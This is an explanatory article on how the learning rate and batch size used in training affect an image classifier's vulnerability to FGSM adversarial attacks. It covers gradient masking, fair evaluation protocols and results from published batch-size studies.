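# How the learning rate used in training affects an image classifier's vulnerability to FGSM attacks

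## What are the learning rate and FGSM, and how could one affect the other?

The learning rate sets how far a neural network's weights move at each training step. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is a way of fooling a trained image classifier. It shifts every pixel slightly up or down, whichever raises the classifier's error. People usually can't see the change, but the classifier may now label a panda as a gibbon.

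Every training run needs a learning rate anyway, so if some rates left a network harder to fool, the protection would come almost free. The usual defence, adversarial training, is expensive, because it means attacking the training images afresh throughout training. (Standard training involves no attacked images, though it often crops the pictures or flips them left to right at random.)

### Training, and what counts as a large learning rate

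Experiments commonly use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour pictures that Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. The pictures fall into ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives an image as a list of 3,072 numbers, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. Some experiments instead use MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits.

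The classifiers are mostly convolutional networks. Their layers slide small grids of weights across the image, so each grid can detect the same pattern anywhere in the image. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. ResNet-18, a frequent choice, has 18 layers and shortcut connections that let signals skip some of them. Its CIFAR version has 11,173,962 weights, according to *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025).

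Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The standard procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step it takes a batch of B training images, computes how the loss would change with each weight, and moves the weights the other way. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, write the full update, with momentum and weight decay, in a form equivalent to this:

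gₜ = (average gradient of the loss over the B images) + λθₜ

vₜ = μvₜ₋₁ + gₜ

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηvₜ

Here θ stands for all the weights and η is the learning rate. The term λθₜ is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. Momentum comes from the velocity v, which keeps a fraction μ of the previous step's movement. Typical values for CIFAR-10, and the defaults in Zimmer and Karame's experiments, are η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005, μ = 0.9 and B = 128. With batches of 128, one pass through all 50,000 training images (an epoch) takes 391 updates.

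If the gradient stayed the same for many steps, a momentum of 0.9 would build the velocity up to ten times the gradient, so the weights can move a good deal further per step than η times the gradient. η also multiplies the weight-decay term, so a higher rate pulls the weights towards zero faster. Raising η and shrinking the batch size B can have similar effects, because a gradient averaged over fewer images is a noisier estimate of the gradient over the whole training set, and η scales that noise along with the signal.

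Few people keep η fixed for a whole run. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), the paper that introduced ResNets, started at 0.1, divided the rate by ten after 32,000 updates and again after 48,000, and stopped training at 64,000. Zimmer and Karame let the rate fall smoothly along a cosine curve. So "trained at 0.1" normally means "started at 0.1". One exception is *On residual network depth* (2025), which reports a sweep of constant rates from 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.001) to 2⁻¹ (0.5).

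For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 using SGD with momentum, a learning rate of 0.1 is large and 0.001 is small. Zimmer and Karame trained such networks at fifteen rates between 0.0001 and 0.4 and measured their clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images classified correctly. It was 83% at 0.0001, 89% at 0.001, 93% at 0.01 and 95% at 0.1, but fell to 93% at 0.4.

Those figures do not carry over to other set-ups. Adam, a popular alternative to SGD, rescales the step for each weight separately, and in *Directional Curvature from Armijo Backtracking* (2026) a ResNet-18 trained with Adam reached 93.5% accuracy at a rate of 0.001 but diverged on the first update at rates of 0.1 and above. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), accuracy peaked at 80.7% with a rate of 0.01 and dropped to 60.9% at 0.1. Even the original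 ResNet recipe had to be adjusted for a 110-layer network, which had trouble starting to learn at 0.1, so about the first 400 updates used a rate of 0.01.

Theory suggests that what counts as a large learning rate depends on the network. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) classifies rates as small, large or divergent by comparing them with the curvature of the loss at the start of training, which differs between networks. "Large" is therefore best read as "near the top of the range in which a given set-up still trains".

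### The attack

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed FGSM as a quick way to produce misleading images. Training already relies on backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. The same algorithm can continue back to the pixels and give the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. FGSM keeps only the sign of each of these derivatives:

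x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

In this formula, x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss, and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel. FGSM changes each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file. Implementations usually then clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, as Inkawhich (2018) does in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the software library PyTorch.

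A network's resistance to attack is measured by its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly after a given attack at a given ε. Inkawhich's small convolutional network for MNIST classifies 98.7% of the digits correctly when ε is 0. That falls to 90.6% at ε = 0.1, 55.8% at 0.2 and 16.5% at 0.3. The decline starts slowly and then steepens, so a comparison of two networks can look quite different depending on the ε used. Colour photographs need far smaller changes to be misclassified. In Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 panda example, an ε of 0.007 changed the classification made by GoogLeNet, then a leading network.

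FGSM needs the target's weights and takes one step. Three other kinds of attack come up constantly alongside it.

- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small gradient-sign steps, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling the image back whenever a pixel strays more than ε from its original value.
- In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered image on a substitute network, the surrogate, and then shows it to the target.
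- A query attack works only from the target's outputs on images that the attacker chooses.

A classifier's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack, so a robustness figure means little unless the attack is named. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network against several attacks at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD. When the FGSM images were computed on an independently trained copy of the network, accuracy was 67.0%. Later networks do better against these attacks.

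### How much damage one step can do

A short calculation shows which properties of a network decide the outcome. Change the image by a small amount δ, with δᵢ the change to pixel value i. To first order, which means treating the loss as a straight slope around the image, the loss changes by

δ₁ · ∂L/∂x₁ + δ₂ · ∂L/∂x₂ + … + δ₃₀₇₂ · ∂L/∂x₃₀₇₂

No δᵢ may exceed ε in size. The sum is therefore largest when every δᵢ equals ε times the sign of its own derivative, which is exactly the FGSM step. Each term then contributes ε|∂L/∂xᵢ|, and the total is

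increase in loss ≈ ε × (sum of the absolute input gradients)

A higher loss is not yet a wrong answer. For that, the correct class has to lose its lead. Call the gap between its score and the highest other score the margin. The same argument applies to the gap: one step of size ε can shrink it by about ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives of the gap with respect to the pixels, and the prediction flips when that change exceeds the margin. (With ten classes FGSM may do slightly worse than this, since it follows the gradient of the loss, which mixes all the wrong classes together, rather than the gradient of the gap to the nearest rival.)

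Take the simplest possible classifier, one that chooses between two classes by multiplying each of the 3,072 pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. A positive total means one class and a negative total the other, so the margin is just the size of the total. Suppose the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01. FGSM at ε = 8/255 then moves the total by

(8/255) × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

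The attack changes the predicted class of an image with a margin of 0.8, but not of one with a margin of 1.2, which still has a margin of 0.24 afterward. Because this classifier's gradient is the same everywhere, the calculation is exact as long as no pixel hits the limits of 0 and 1, and PGD could do no better than FGSM.

Random changes of the same size are nearly harmless compared with FGSM's. If every weight had size 0.01 and each pixel were shifted in a random direction, most of the shifts would cancel, leaving a typical change of about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. FGSM is strong because it makes thousands of negligible changes all push the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the damage should grow in proportion to the number of pixels. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected this in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*.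 Networks with more inputs normally start with smaller weights, so the damage grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

Deep networks are not linear, so a straight-line estimate of their vulnerability needs testing. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 by training many networks of the same six-layer convolutional design, with several defences at several strengths. When they plotted the share of images whose predicted class an attack could change against the average size of the input gradients, the networks fell close to a single curve, regardless of the defence. The attack was PGD, which does not depend on the first-order approximation, so this is good evidence that the estimate holds for deep networks. However, they used an ε of 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of 8/255, and a straight-line approximation becomes less accurate as the perturbation grows.

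Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their output is made up of flat pieces joined at creases. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a line drawn from an image in the FGSM direction crossed significantly more creases than a line in a random direction. The paper presents this as a refutation of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation. The estimate may still hold, since the loss can rise at a fairly steady rate along a path that crosses many creases. At 8/255, though, it is safer to use the sum of input gradients to judge which of two networks is more vulnerable than to predict how many images will change classification.

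### Where the learning rate could come in

The FGSM formula contains the weights, the image, the label and ε, but not the learning rate η. Two networks with identical weights would fail on the same images, even if one was trained at a learning rate of 0.1 and the other at 0.001. The learning rate can therefore affect vulnerability to FGSM only by changing the final weights.

The learning rate could influence vulnerability to FGSM because many different settings of a network's weights fit the training set about equally well. A ResNet-18, for example, has more than 11 million weights and only 50,000 CIFAR-10 images to fit. Settings that fit equally well can still differ in their margins and input gradients, and networks with similar clean accuracy can differ in robustness. After standard training, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly and 6.4% after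 FGSM at ε = 0.3, while the figures for Inkawhich's network were 98.7% and 16.5%. The two networks differ in design, so the gap cannot be attributed to the learning rate.

The linear example shows that a different learning rate would help against FGSM only if it made the input gradients smaller relative to the margins. Suppose a different rate had led training to weights with a mean absolute value of 0.008 instead of 0.01. FGSM would then move the total by 0.77, which is too little to flip the image with a margin of 0.8. But if the smaller weights had also cut that margin by the same fifth, to 0.64, the image would flip just as before.

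It is not obvious why the learning rate should affect vulnerability to FGSM. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, whereas FGSM keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. The best-known effect of a large learning rate is that it steers training away from regions of high sharpness, where the loss curves steeply as the weights change. Vulnerability to FGSM depends on how the loss changes with the image.

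## When can the FGSM scores of two trained networks be compared?

Suppose a ResNet-18 trained at a learning rate of 0.1 classifies 30% of its test images correctly under FGSM, and one trained at 0.001 classifies only 20% correctly. The larger rate may have made the network harder to fool, but the gap could also appear because FGSM did not work properly on one of the networks, because the network trained at 0.001 had not finished training, or by chance.

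### Vanished gradients

Multiplying all of any trained classifier's output scores by 100 changes none of its predictions, on clean or altered images, because the highest score stays the highest. The new network is therefore exactly as easy to fool as the original, but FGSM may fail on it almost completely.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the network gives the correct class. To turn scores into probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the resulting input gradient in a form equivalent to this, with z for the scores and y for the correct class:

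∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + (sum over the wrong classes i of p_i ∇ₓz_i)

When the network is confident, 1 − p_y and every p_i are close to zero. With two classes and a margin of 2, the wrong class has a probability of 12%. At a margin of 200, its probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, but the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the whole gradient to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the image unchanged, and the result is counted as a failed attack. This is an example of gradient masking, in which an attack fails because it has no usable gradient, even though there are misclassified images close to the original.

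Rounding starts to affect FGSM at margins well below 200. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, found that standard 32-bit code rounds the correct class's part of the gradient to zero above a margin of about 16.6, while the wrong classes' parts last until about 88. (Their margin compares the correct class's score with all the others combined, so with ten classes it is at most 2.2 smaller than the gap to the highest rival.) Between those limits, FGSM still changes the image, but it uses only the part of the gradient that raises the wrong classes' scores and loses the part that lowers the correct class's score. The lower limit is 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic and only 5.5 in bf16, a 16-bit format.

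The scale of a network's logits has a small effect on FGSM even without rounding. If the correct class's logit exceeds one rival's by 2 and another's by 3, the closer rival has about 2.7 times as much weight in the gradient. Multiplying all the logits by ten raises that ratio to about 22,000, which can flip the gradient's sign for some pixels.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports an extreme case, a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with an unusual loss as a proposed defence but without adversarial images. Under PGD at ε = 8/255, the network's robust accuracy was 90.2%. Dividing its scores by a million reduced this to 12.9% under the same attack, or 2.5% with larger steps. The paper's own attack, FAB, does not depend on the scale of the scores and reduced robust accuracy to 0.3%.

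Ordinary networks show a milder form of gradient masking. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) ran ten steps of PGD on a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The attack failed on just 0.25% of the images. The sum of the absolute input gradients averaged 0.030 on those images, compared with 3,021 on the images where the attack succeeded. A stronger set of attacks succeeded on every image. Masking therefore mattered for very few images in this test, but the share may be different for FGSM, which takes only one step, and may also vary with the learning rate.

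### How the rate changes the scale of the scores

Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, it can keep lowering the loss just by enlarging its output scores. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that this growth dominates the updates after that point in small networks trained mostly on modular arithmetic without weight decay. The growth continued until the training gradients rounded to zero, which happened later in 64-bit arithmetic.

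For an image with a large margin m, the loss and its gradient are both about e⁻ᵐ, so the margin grows roughly as the logarithm of the learning rate η times the number of updates. By a rough estimate, raising η a hundredfold for the same number of updates adds about ln 100, or 4.6, to the margin, which could take it from 13 to 17.6, past the first of the 32-bit limits. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved a version of this logarithmic growth for a class of deep networks without bias terms.

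Learning rate schedules can have a much larger effect. Lyu and Li also trained MNIST networks with a rate that rose as the loss fell, and after 9,000 epochs the training loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. That implies margins above 1,800 on every training image, so an ordinary 32-bit FGSM could not alter any of them. Longer training may also make a network truly more robust, but an attack on the loss cannot separate that gain from growth in the network's output scores. Lowering the rate can also increase confidence. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) shows a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR, with a rate that dropped at epoch 250. After the drop, its test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%, while its test loss rose, a sign of growing overconfidence.

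Weight decay counteracts this growth. Barron and colleagues showed that with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, the learning rate η cancels out of the equation for the final margin. In a small arithmetic task with strong weight decay, the margin levelled off near 18. But a short run at a small learning rate may stop long before the margin levels off, so a sweep with a fixed number of epochs can still produce networks with very different scales.

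### Attacks that still work

The simplest remedy is to run FGSM on the gap between the scores instead of on the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ(highest wrong score − correct score))

Multiplying all the scores by 100 multiplies this gradient by 100 without changing its signs, and the gradient has no exponentials that could round to zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps cross-entropy but first divides the scores by the image's own margin, treated as a constant, and multiplies them by a factor derived from theory. Every correctly classified image then has the same moderate margin when the computer takes the gradient.

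PGD is a useful addition to FGSM if it uses a different loss. If the gradient of FGSM's loss is zero at the start and still zero after a small random shift, PGD on that loss makes no progress however many steps it takes. AutoAttack, introduced by Croce and Hein, avoids relying on one loss by combining PGD on cross-entropy, PGD on a rescaled score gap, FAB, and Square Attack, which needs only the network's outputs. When they ran it on more than 50 published defences, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and for 13 networks the drop was over ten percentage points.

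At the customary ε of 8/255, a strong attack will reduce the accuracy of nearly every network with standard training to almost zero, whatever its learning rate, so the networks' scores will barely differ. In the FAB paper, the smallest change that fooled a CIFAR-10 network trained this way averaged 0.006, or about 1.5/255. Comparing such networks under a strong attack therefore requires a smaller ε, near 1/255 or 2/255.

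An attack that does not follow gradients gives a further check. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, searched the regions in which a piecewise linear network is linear. They limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, rather than the change to each pixel. At the largest distance they tried, a standard network for German traffic signs kept 26.8% accuracy under a single run of PGD and 10.8% under their attack. A standard CIFAR-10 network kept 18.2% and 9.8%. But a long run of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which does follow gradients, lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy to 9.2%, so the single run of PGD had missed adversarial images that gradients could find.

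### What else changes with the rate

A network trained at a very small learning rate for a fixed number of epochs may not have finished learning. In Zimmer and Karame's experiments, a rate of 0.0001 gave 83% clean accuracy and 0.1 gave 95%. Images misclassified before the attack count as failures, so the undertrained network starts twelve points behind. To adjust for such differences, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, divided accuracy on attacked images by accuracy on clean ones. If both networks had a robust accuracy of 25%, the ratio would be 30% for the undertrained one and 26% for the other. The ratio can also bias the comparison, because the images that an undertrained network gets right are probably the easy ones. It helps to also report robust accuracy on the images that both networks classify correctly before the attack.

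The effect of weight decay is harder to separate from that of the learning rate, because a higher rate also makes the weights decay faster. Over 200 epochs of 391 updates each, with λ = 0.0005, a momentum of 0.9 and a constant learning rate of η = 0.001, weight decay acting alone would shrink the starting weights by about a third. At η = 0.1, it would shrink them by a factor of e³⁹, leaving practically nothing of them.

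Holding ηλ constant fixes the speed of decay, but λ then differs between runs, and λ sets how heavily training penalises large weights. In *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks had a robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD of 48.3% at λ = 0.0003, 54.1% at 0.0005 and 49.7% at 0.0007. These numbers do not carry over to standard training, but a gap of almost six points is large enough to be mistaken for an effect of the learning rate.

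Most ResNets also use batch normalisation, which complicates the comparison. It rescales the signals inside the network to a standard spread, so multiplying the weights just before a batch normalisation layer by a constant leaves that layer's output unchanged. The effective learning rate therefore depends on the size of a step relative to the size of the weights. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) notes that weight decay raises the effective learning rate by shrinking the weights.

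Batch size and momentum are easier to hold fixed. Some recipes tie the learning rate to the batch size. For example, *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) starts from a batch size of 128 and a rate of 0.1 and multiplies both by the same factor. A sweep that follows this rule changes both at once, so their effects can't be separated. Under a steady gradient, raising momentum from 0.9 to 0.99 moves the weights ten times as far, much like a tenfold increase in η.

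### Which networks to compare

Comparing networks after the same number of epochs shows which learning rate gives the more robust network for a given training budget. Any undertraining should count in this comparison, but the result does little to explain why the networks differ.

Matching by training loss is better for learning whether large rates find a different kind of solution. Each run stops when its loss on unaltered training images reaches the same value, say 0.01, which corresponds to a probability of 99% for the correct class and a margin of about 4.6. This also makes the scales of the scores roughly similar. However, a run with a small rate may need many times more updates to reach that loss, and a run with a large rate may stay above it until the rate is lowered. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) used a related criterion with adversarially trained networks,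 tuning its settings so that each network reached 90% accuracy on clean training images.

Someone choosing a network to deploy may care most about robustness at equal clean accuracy. But if one learning rate can reach 95% clean accuracy and another only 89%, matching them requires stopping the more accurate run early. A difference in their FGSM scores could then be due either to the learning rate or to one network having finished training when the other had not.

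No form of matching isolates the learning rate completely, so a ranking of the networks that holds under all three is much more convincing than one that appears only when the networks are trained for equal epochs.

### Chance

The standard error of a robust accuracy p measured on n test images is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy of 25%, that is 1.4 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 28%. The difference between two such networks tested on separate samples has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be due to chance. Using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images cuts the standard error for one network to 0.4 points. With 100 images, the number Croce, Rauber and Hein used for their largest networks, it rises to 4.3 points.

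Testing both networks on the same images reduces the standard error, because an image on which they agree adds nothing to the difference. Suppose 80 of 1,000 attacked images are classified correctly only by network A and 50 only by network B. The difference is again 3 points, but its standard error is now about √130/1,000, or 1.1 points.

All of this concerns two particular trained networks. Training the same design again at the same rate, with new random starting weights and a new order of images, produces a different network with a different robust accuracy. With 50,000 test images, Kurakin and colleagues could calculate very narrow confidence intervals, but those intervals account only for the choice of images, not for variation between training runs. If robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across runs at each rate, the difference between single runs at two rates has a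 standard error of 2.8 points, even with unlimited test images. Averaging five runs at each rate reduces the standard error to 1.3 points.

### A protocol for a fair sweep

1. Fix the architecture, data, optimiser, batch size, momentum and shape of the schedule. Vary the starting rate in steps of about three, from clearly too small to nearly divergent, with at least five training runs per rate.
2. Do the sweep once with λ fixed and once with ηλ fixed.
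3. Save the networks throughout training, and compare them at equal epochs, equal training loss and equal clean accuracy. Choose which to compare using images kept apart from the test set.
4. Run FGSM on all the test images at several values of ε, once on the loss and once on the score gap. Record how often the loss gradient is exactly zero.
5. Run PGD on the score gap, and AutoAttack, at an ε small enough to leave some images correctly classified.
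6. Report clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the spread between runs for every rate. If the advantage of one rate disappears when the attack switches from the loss to the score gap, put it down to the attack.

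## What happens to FGSM accuracy when the learning rate or batch size changes?

Few studies have measured accuracy under FGSM attack (FGSM accuracy) at several learning rates. Their results mostly show it rising with the learning rate, at least while the rate is fairly low. The evidence on batch size is better, and it is relevant because enlarging the batch affects training in much the same way as lowering the learning rate. In the batch-size experiments, FGSM accuracy usually fell as batches became large. All this work dates from 2018 to 2021, and most of it used small networks.

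### Changing the learning rate itself

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness for Free with Snapshot Ensemble*, Wang (2021) trained a small convolutional network from a PyTorch tutorial on CIFAR-10 at learning rates of 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. Each network was trained for 20 epochs on unaltered images, with a momentum of 0.9 and no weight decay. Networks trained at higher rates were more accurate under FGSM at ε up to 0.04. The order was the same on MNIST, with slight differences. Wang plots these results without tabulating them, but reports an accuracy of about 20% at ε = 0.01 for CIFAR-10 networks trained with momentum.

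Wang also conjectures that an excessively large rate could be as harmful as a small one, since training may not converge. The highest rate in the experiment was 0.02, a fifth of the usual starting rate for a ResNet-18, so the results cover only the lower part of the range.

The networks trained at small rates may not have finished learning, since they trained for only 20 epochs, a tenth as long as Zimmer and Karame's. Wang's MNIST results show how much this can matter. With plain SGD, which has no momentum and so takes shorter steps, FGSM accuracy at ε = 0.01 started at 18% and climbed slowly to 93%. With momentum, it was above 92% after nearly every epoch from the second on. A change of 0.01 is almost harmless on MNIST, so the low early figures must come from a network that had barely learned to read digits.

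The momentum results on CIFAR-10 are harder to explain. Raising momentum from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the steps about five times as long under a steady gradient, and it raised FGSM accuracy, just as a higher learning rate did. But plain SGD scored about 30% at ε = 0.01, ten points more than the networks trained with momentum. If longer steps protected a network, plain SGD, which takes the shortest steps, should have scored lowest. Perhaps the plain SGD network was still early in training, with small weights and small gradients. If so, undertraining can raise FGSM accuracy as well as lower it.

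Wang also ran PGD and found much the same pattern, but this was hardly an independent check. The attack took two steps of 0.02 each. At ε = 0.01, a single step exceeds the maximum perturbation, so the attack amounts to applying FGSM twice.

Wang's paper is mainly about a snapshot ensemble, which adds up the outputs that one network gives after each of its last few updates. With momentum, the ensemble scored roughly ten points higher than the single network, and it gained more at larger learning rates. This is expected, because a larger rate moves the weights further between updates, so the snapshots differ more and combining them helps more. A large rate therefore helps a single network less than the ensemble results suggest.

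### Two hyperparameter studies that left the rate out

Burkard and Lagesse (2019), in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, varied many settings of a small MNIST network, one at a time, but not the learning rate. Instead of FGSM, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change, measured as a straight-line distance, that makes the network give an image a chosen wrong label. The average distance for their standard network was 2.28, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 across 100 trainings.

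Between 32 and 512, larger batch sizes slightly lowered the distance. Burkard and Lagesse rated the effect as low, which on their scale means three to five standard deviations, or about 0.09 to 0.15. Momentum had no significant effect, even though raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 makes the steps about four times as long. This is some evidence that step length matters little for a network of this kind once it reaches the 98% accuracy they required.

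*Adversarial Example Resistant Hyperparameters and Deep Learning Networks* (Hulderson, 2021), a master's thesis supervised by Lagesse, extended the work to larger networks. It tested LeNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50 on five image datasets, using the Carlini–Wagner attack and a variant called EAD. The thesis studied batch size, loss, momentum and optimiser. It again left out the learning rate, although Hulderson sometimes lowered it during training to help networks reach the required accuracy.

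The thesis still shows how much robustness can vary by chance. For each combination of architecture and dataset, Hulderson trained 100 networks with identical settings. On CIFAR-10, the average Carlini–Wagner distance had a standard deviation of 0.10 across the LeNets, 1.7 across the VGG16s and 8.9 across the ResNet-50s. With that much variation, training one ResNet-50 per learning rate would reveal very little about the learning rate's effect.

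Zimmer and Karame ran a newer and much wider sweep of learning rates, but they measured transfer and query attacks.

### Why batch size can stand in for the learning rate

The noise that comes from averaging the gradient over only B images has a variance proportional to 1/B, and the learning rate multiplies that variance by η². Leaving momentum aside, and writing σ² for the variance of a single image's gradient in some direction,

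noise variance per update = η²σ²/B

A smaller η also means that training needs more updates to cover the same ground. If the gradient is fairly steady, the number of updates is proportional to 1/η, so the noise that builds up along the way is proportional to

(1/η) × η²σ²/B = (η/B)σ²

On this argument, the noise in training depends on the learning rate and batch size only through their ratio, η/B, so doubling the batch size has the same effect on the noise as halving the learning rate. If this noise steers training towards more robust networks, FGSM accuracy should fall as batch size grows.

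### FGSM accuracy at eight batch sizes

Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, measured this on several networks. Their most detailed results are for C1, a CIFAR-10 network with two convolutional layers and batch normalisation. They trained without weight decay until the training loss was 0.001 or lower, at which point every network classified all its training images correctly. The table gives accuracies and input gradients for test images, and the sharpness of the training loss.

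| Batch size | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy, ε = 0.01 | FGSM accuracy, ε = 0.02 | Sharpness | Norm of the loss's input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 77.7% | 42.7% | 30.4% | 0.64 | 20.4 |
| 32 | 76.8% | 43.3% | 31.2% | 0.97 | 23.6 |
| 64 | 77.3% | 44.8% | 32.6% | 0.77 | 21.5 |
| 128 | 78.8% | 39.1% | 25.2% | 1.33 | 14.0 |
| 256 | 78.5% | 34.9% | 20.0% | 3.34 | 14.1 |
| 512 | 79.3% | 25.1% | 12.9% | 16.9 | 10.4 |
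| 1,024 | 78.5% | 21.6% | 8.4% | 51.7 | 13.3 |
| 2,048 | 77.3% | 16.3% | 3.8% | 80.2 | 18.1 |

At ε = 0.02, FGSM accuracy fell from 30.4% at a batch size of 16 to 3.8% at 2,048, while clean accuracy stayed between 77% and 79%. Undertraining can't explain the drop, because the networks classified all the training images correctly before the attack, and FGSM accuracy on those images still fell from 48% to 4%. The whole decline happened at batch sizes above 64. Below that, FGSM accuracy was flat or rose slightly with batch size, by an amount that could easily be variation between runs.

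The other networks showed the same trend:

- C2, a deeper CIFAR-10 network, went from 38% at a batch size of 256 to 16% at 2,048, again at ε = 0.02.
- A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 scored 34.5% at a batch size of 64, 33.7% at 128 and 28.4% at 256. Its clean accuracy was 70.8%, 70.9% and 68.6%. The test results listed for 512 are identical to those for 256 in every digit, as is the sharpness, which looks like a copying error.
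- An MNIST network went from 53% at 64 to 19% at 2,048, at ε = 0.2. Its clean accuracy stayed at about 99%.

Yao and colleagues repeated all the experiments at least three times and found the results consistent, though their tables don't include the spread between runs. The 27-point fall for C1 is far too large to be explained by the choice of test images.

### Did the learning rate stay fixed?

Yao and colleagues probably used the same learning rate for every batch size. If they had raised the rate in proportion to the batch size, η/B would not have changed and the argument would not apply. For the batch-size runs, they state only that they trained all networks under the same conditions. In their other experiments, the rate started at 0.01 and halved every five epochs. An appendix also compares the ordinary large-batch recipe with one that scales up the rate, which makes sense only if the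 ordinary recipe does not scale it.

If the learning rate was 0.01 throughout, the η/B rule converts each batch size into an equivalent learning rate at the usual batch size of 128. A batch size of 16 corresponds to a rate of 0.08, 64 to 0.02, and 2,048 to about 0.0006. On this reading, FGSM accuracy hardly changes between 0.08 and 0.02, then collapses as the rate becomes very small. That would be a reason to avoid very small rates, but not to go above the usual ones.

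The translation is only approximate because the rule assumes steps short enough for the gradient to stay fairly steady. The same appendix shows the rule breaking down. At a batch size of 8,000, C1 reached about 75% clean accuracy with or without a scaled-up learning rate. At 10,000, it reached 76% with the ordinary rate but only 10%, no better than guessing, with the scaled-up rate. A large learning rate also keeps training out of sharp regions even without gradient noise, whereas a small batch can do so only through noise.

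With a fixed number of epochs, η/B determines both the amount of noise and how far training progresses. A run of E epochs over n images makes En/B updates, so its progress is proportional to η × En/B. Yao and colleagues largely avoided mixing these two effects by training every network to about the same loss.

Batch normalisation may also play a part. During training it uses statistics from the current batch, so changing the batch size alters the network's behaviour as well as the gradient noise. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* reports that robustness fell with batch size in networks with batch normalisation, but had little or no relation to it in networks without. C1, C2 and the usual ResNet-18 all use batch normalisation. Yao and colleagues' MNIST network does not, yet its FGSM accuracy still fell by 34 points, so batch normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

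### Keeping the ratio constant

Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2019), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Small vs Large Batch Training*, directly tested the ratio of learning rate to batch size. They used C1 and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and two small networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. They trained each network for 100 epochs, using either Yao and colleagues' schedule, a constant learning rate of 0.01, or a rate proportional to the batch size. The proportional rate was 0.00015625 times the batch size, which is 0.01 for a batch size of 64.

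With Yao and colleagues' schedule, FGSM accuracy again fell as batch size grew, although the values differed from the original results. With a constant ratio of learning rate to batch size, FGSM accuracy varied very little with batch size on any of the networks, and PGD gave similarly steady results. The attacks used ε = 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on the other two datasets.

This is close to a direct test of the learning rate. At a batch size of 1,024, keeping the ratio constant would mean training at a learning rate of 0.16 instead of 0.01. If the higher rate preserves the FGSM accuracy that large batches otherwise lose, it helps at a fixed batch size.

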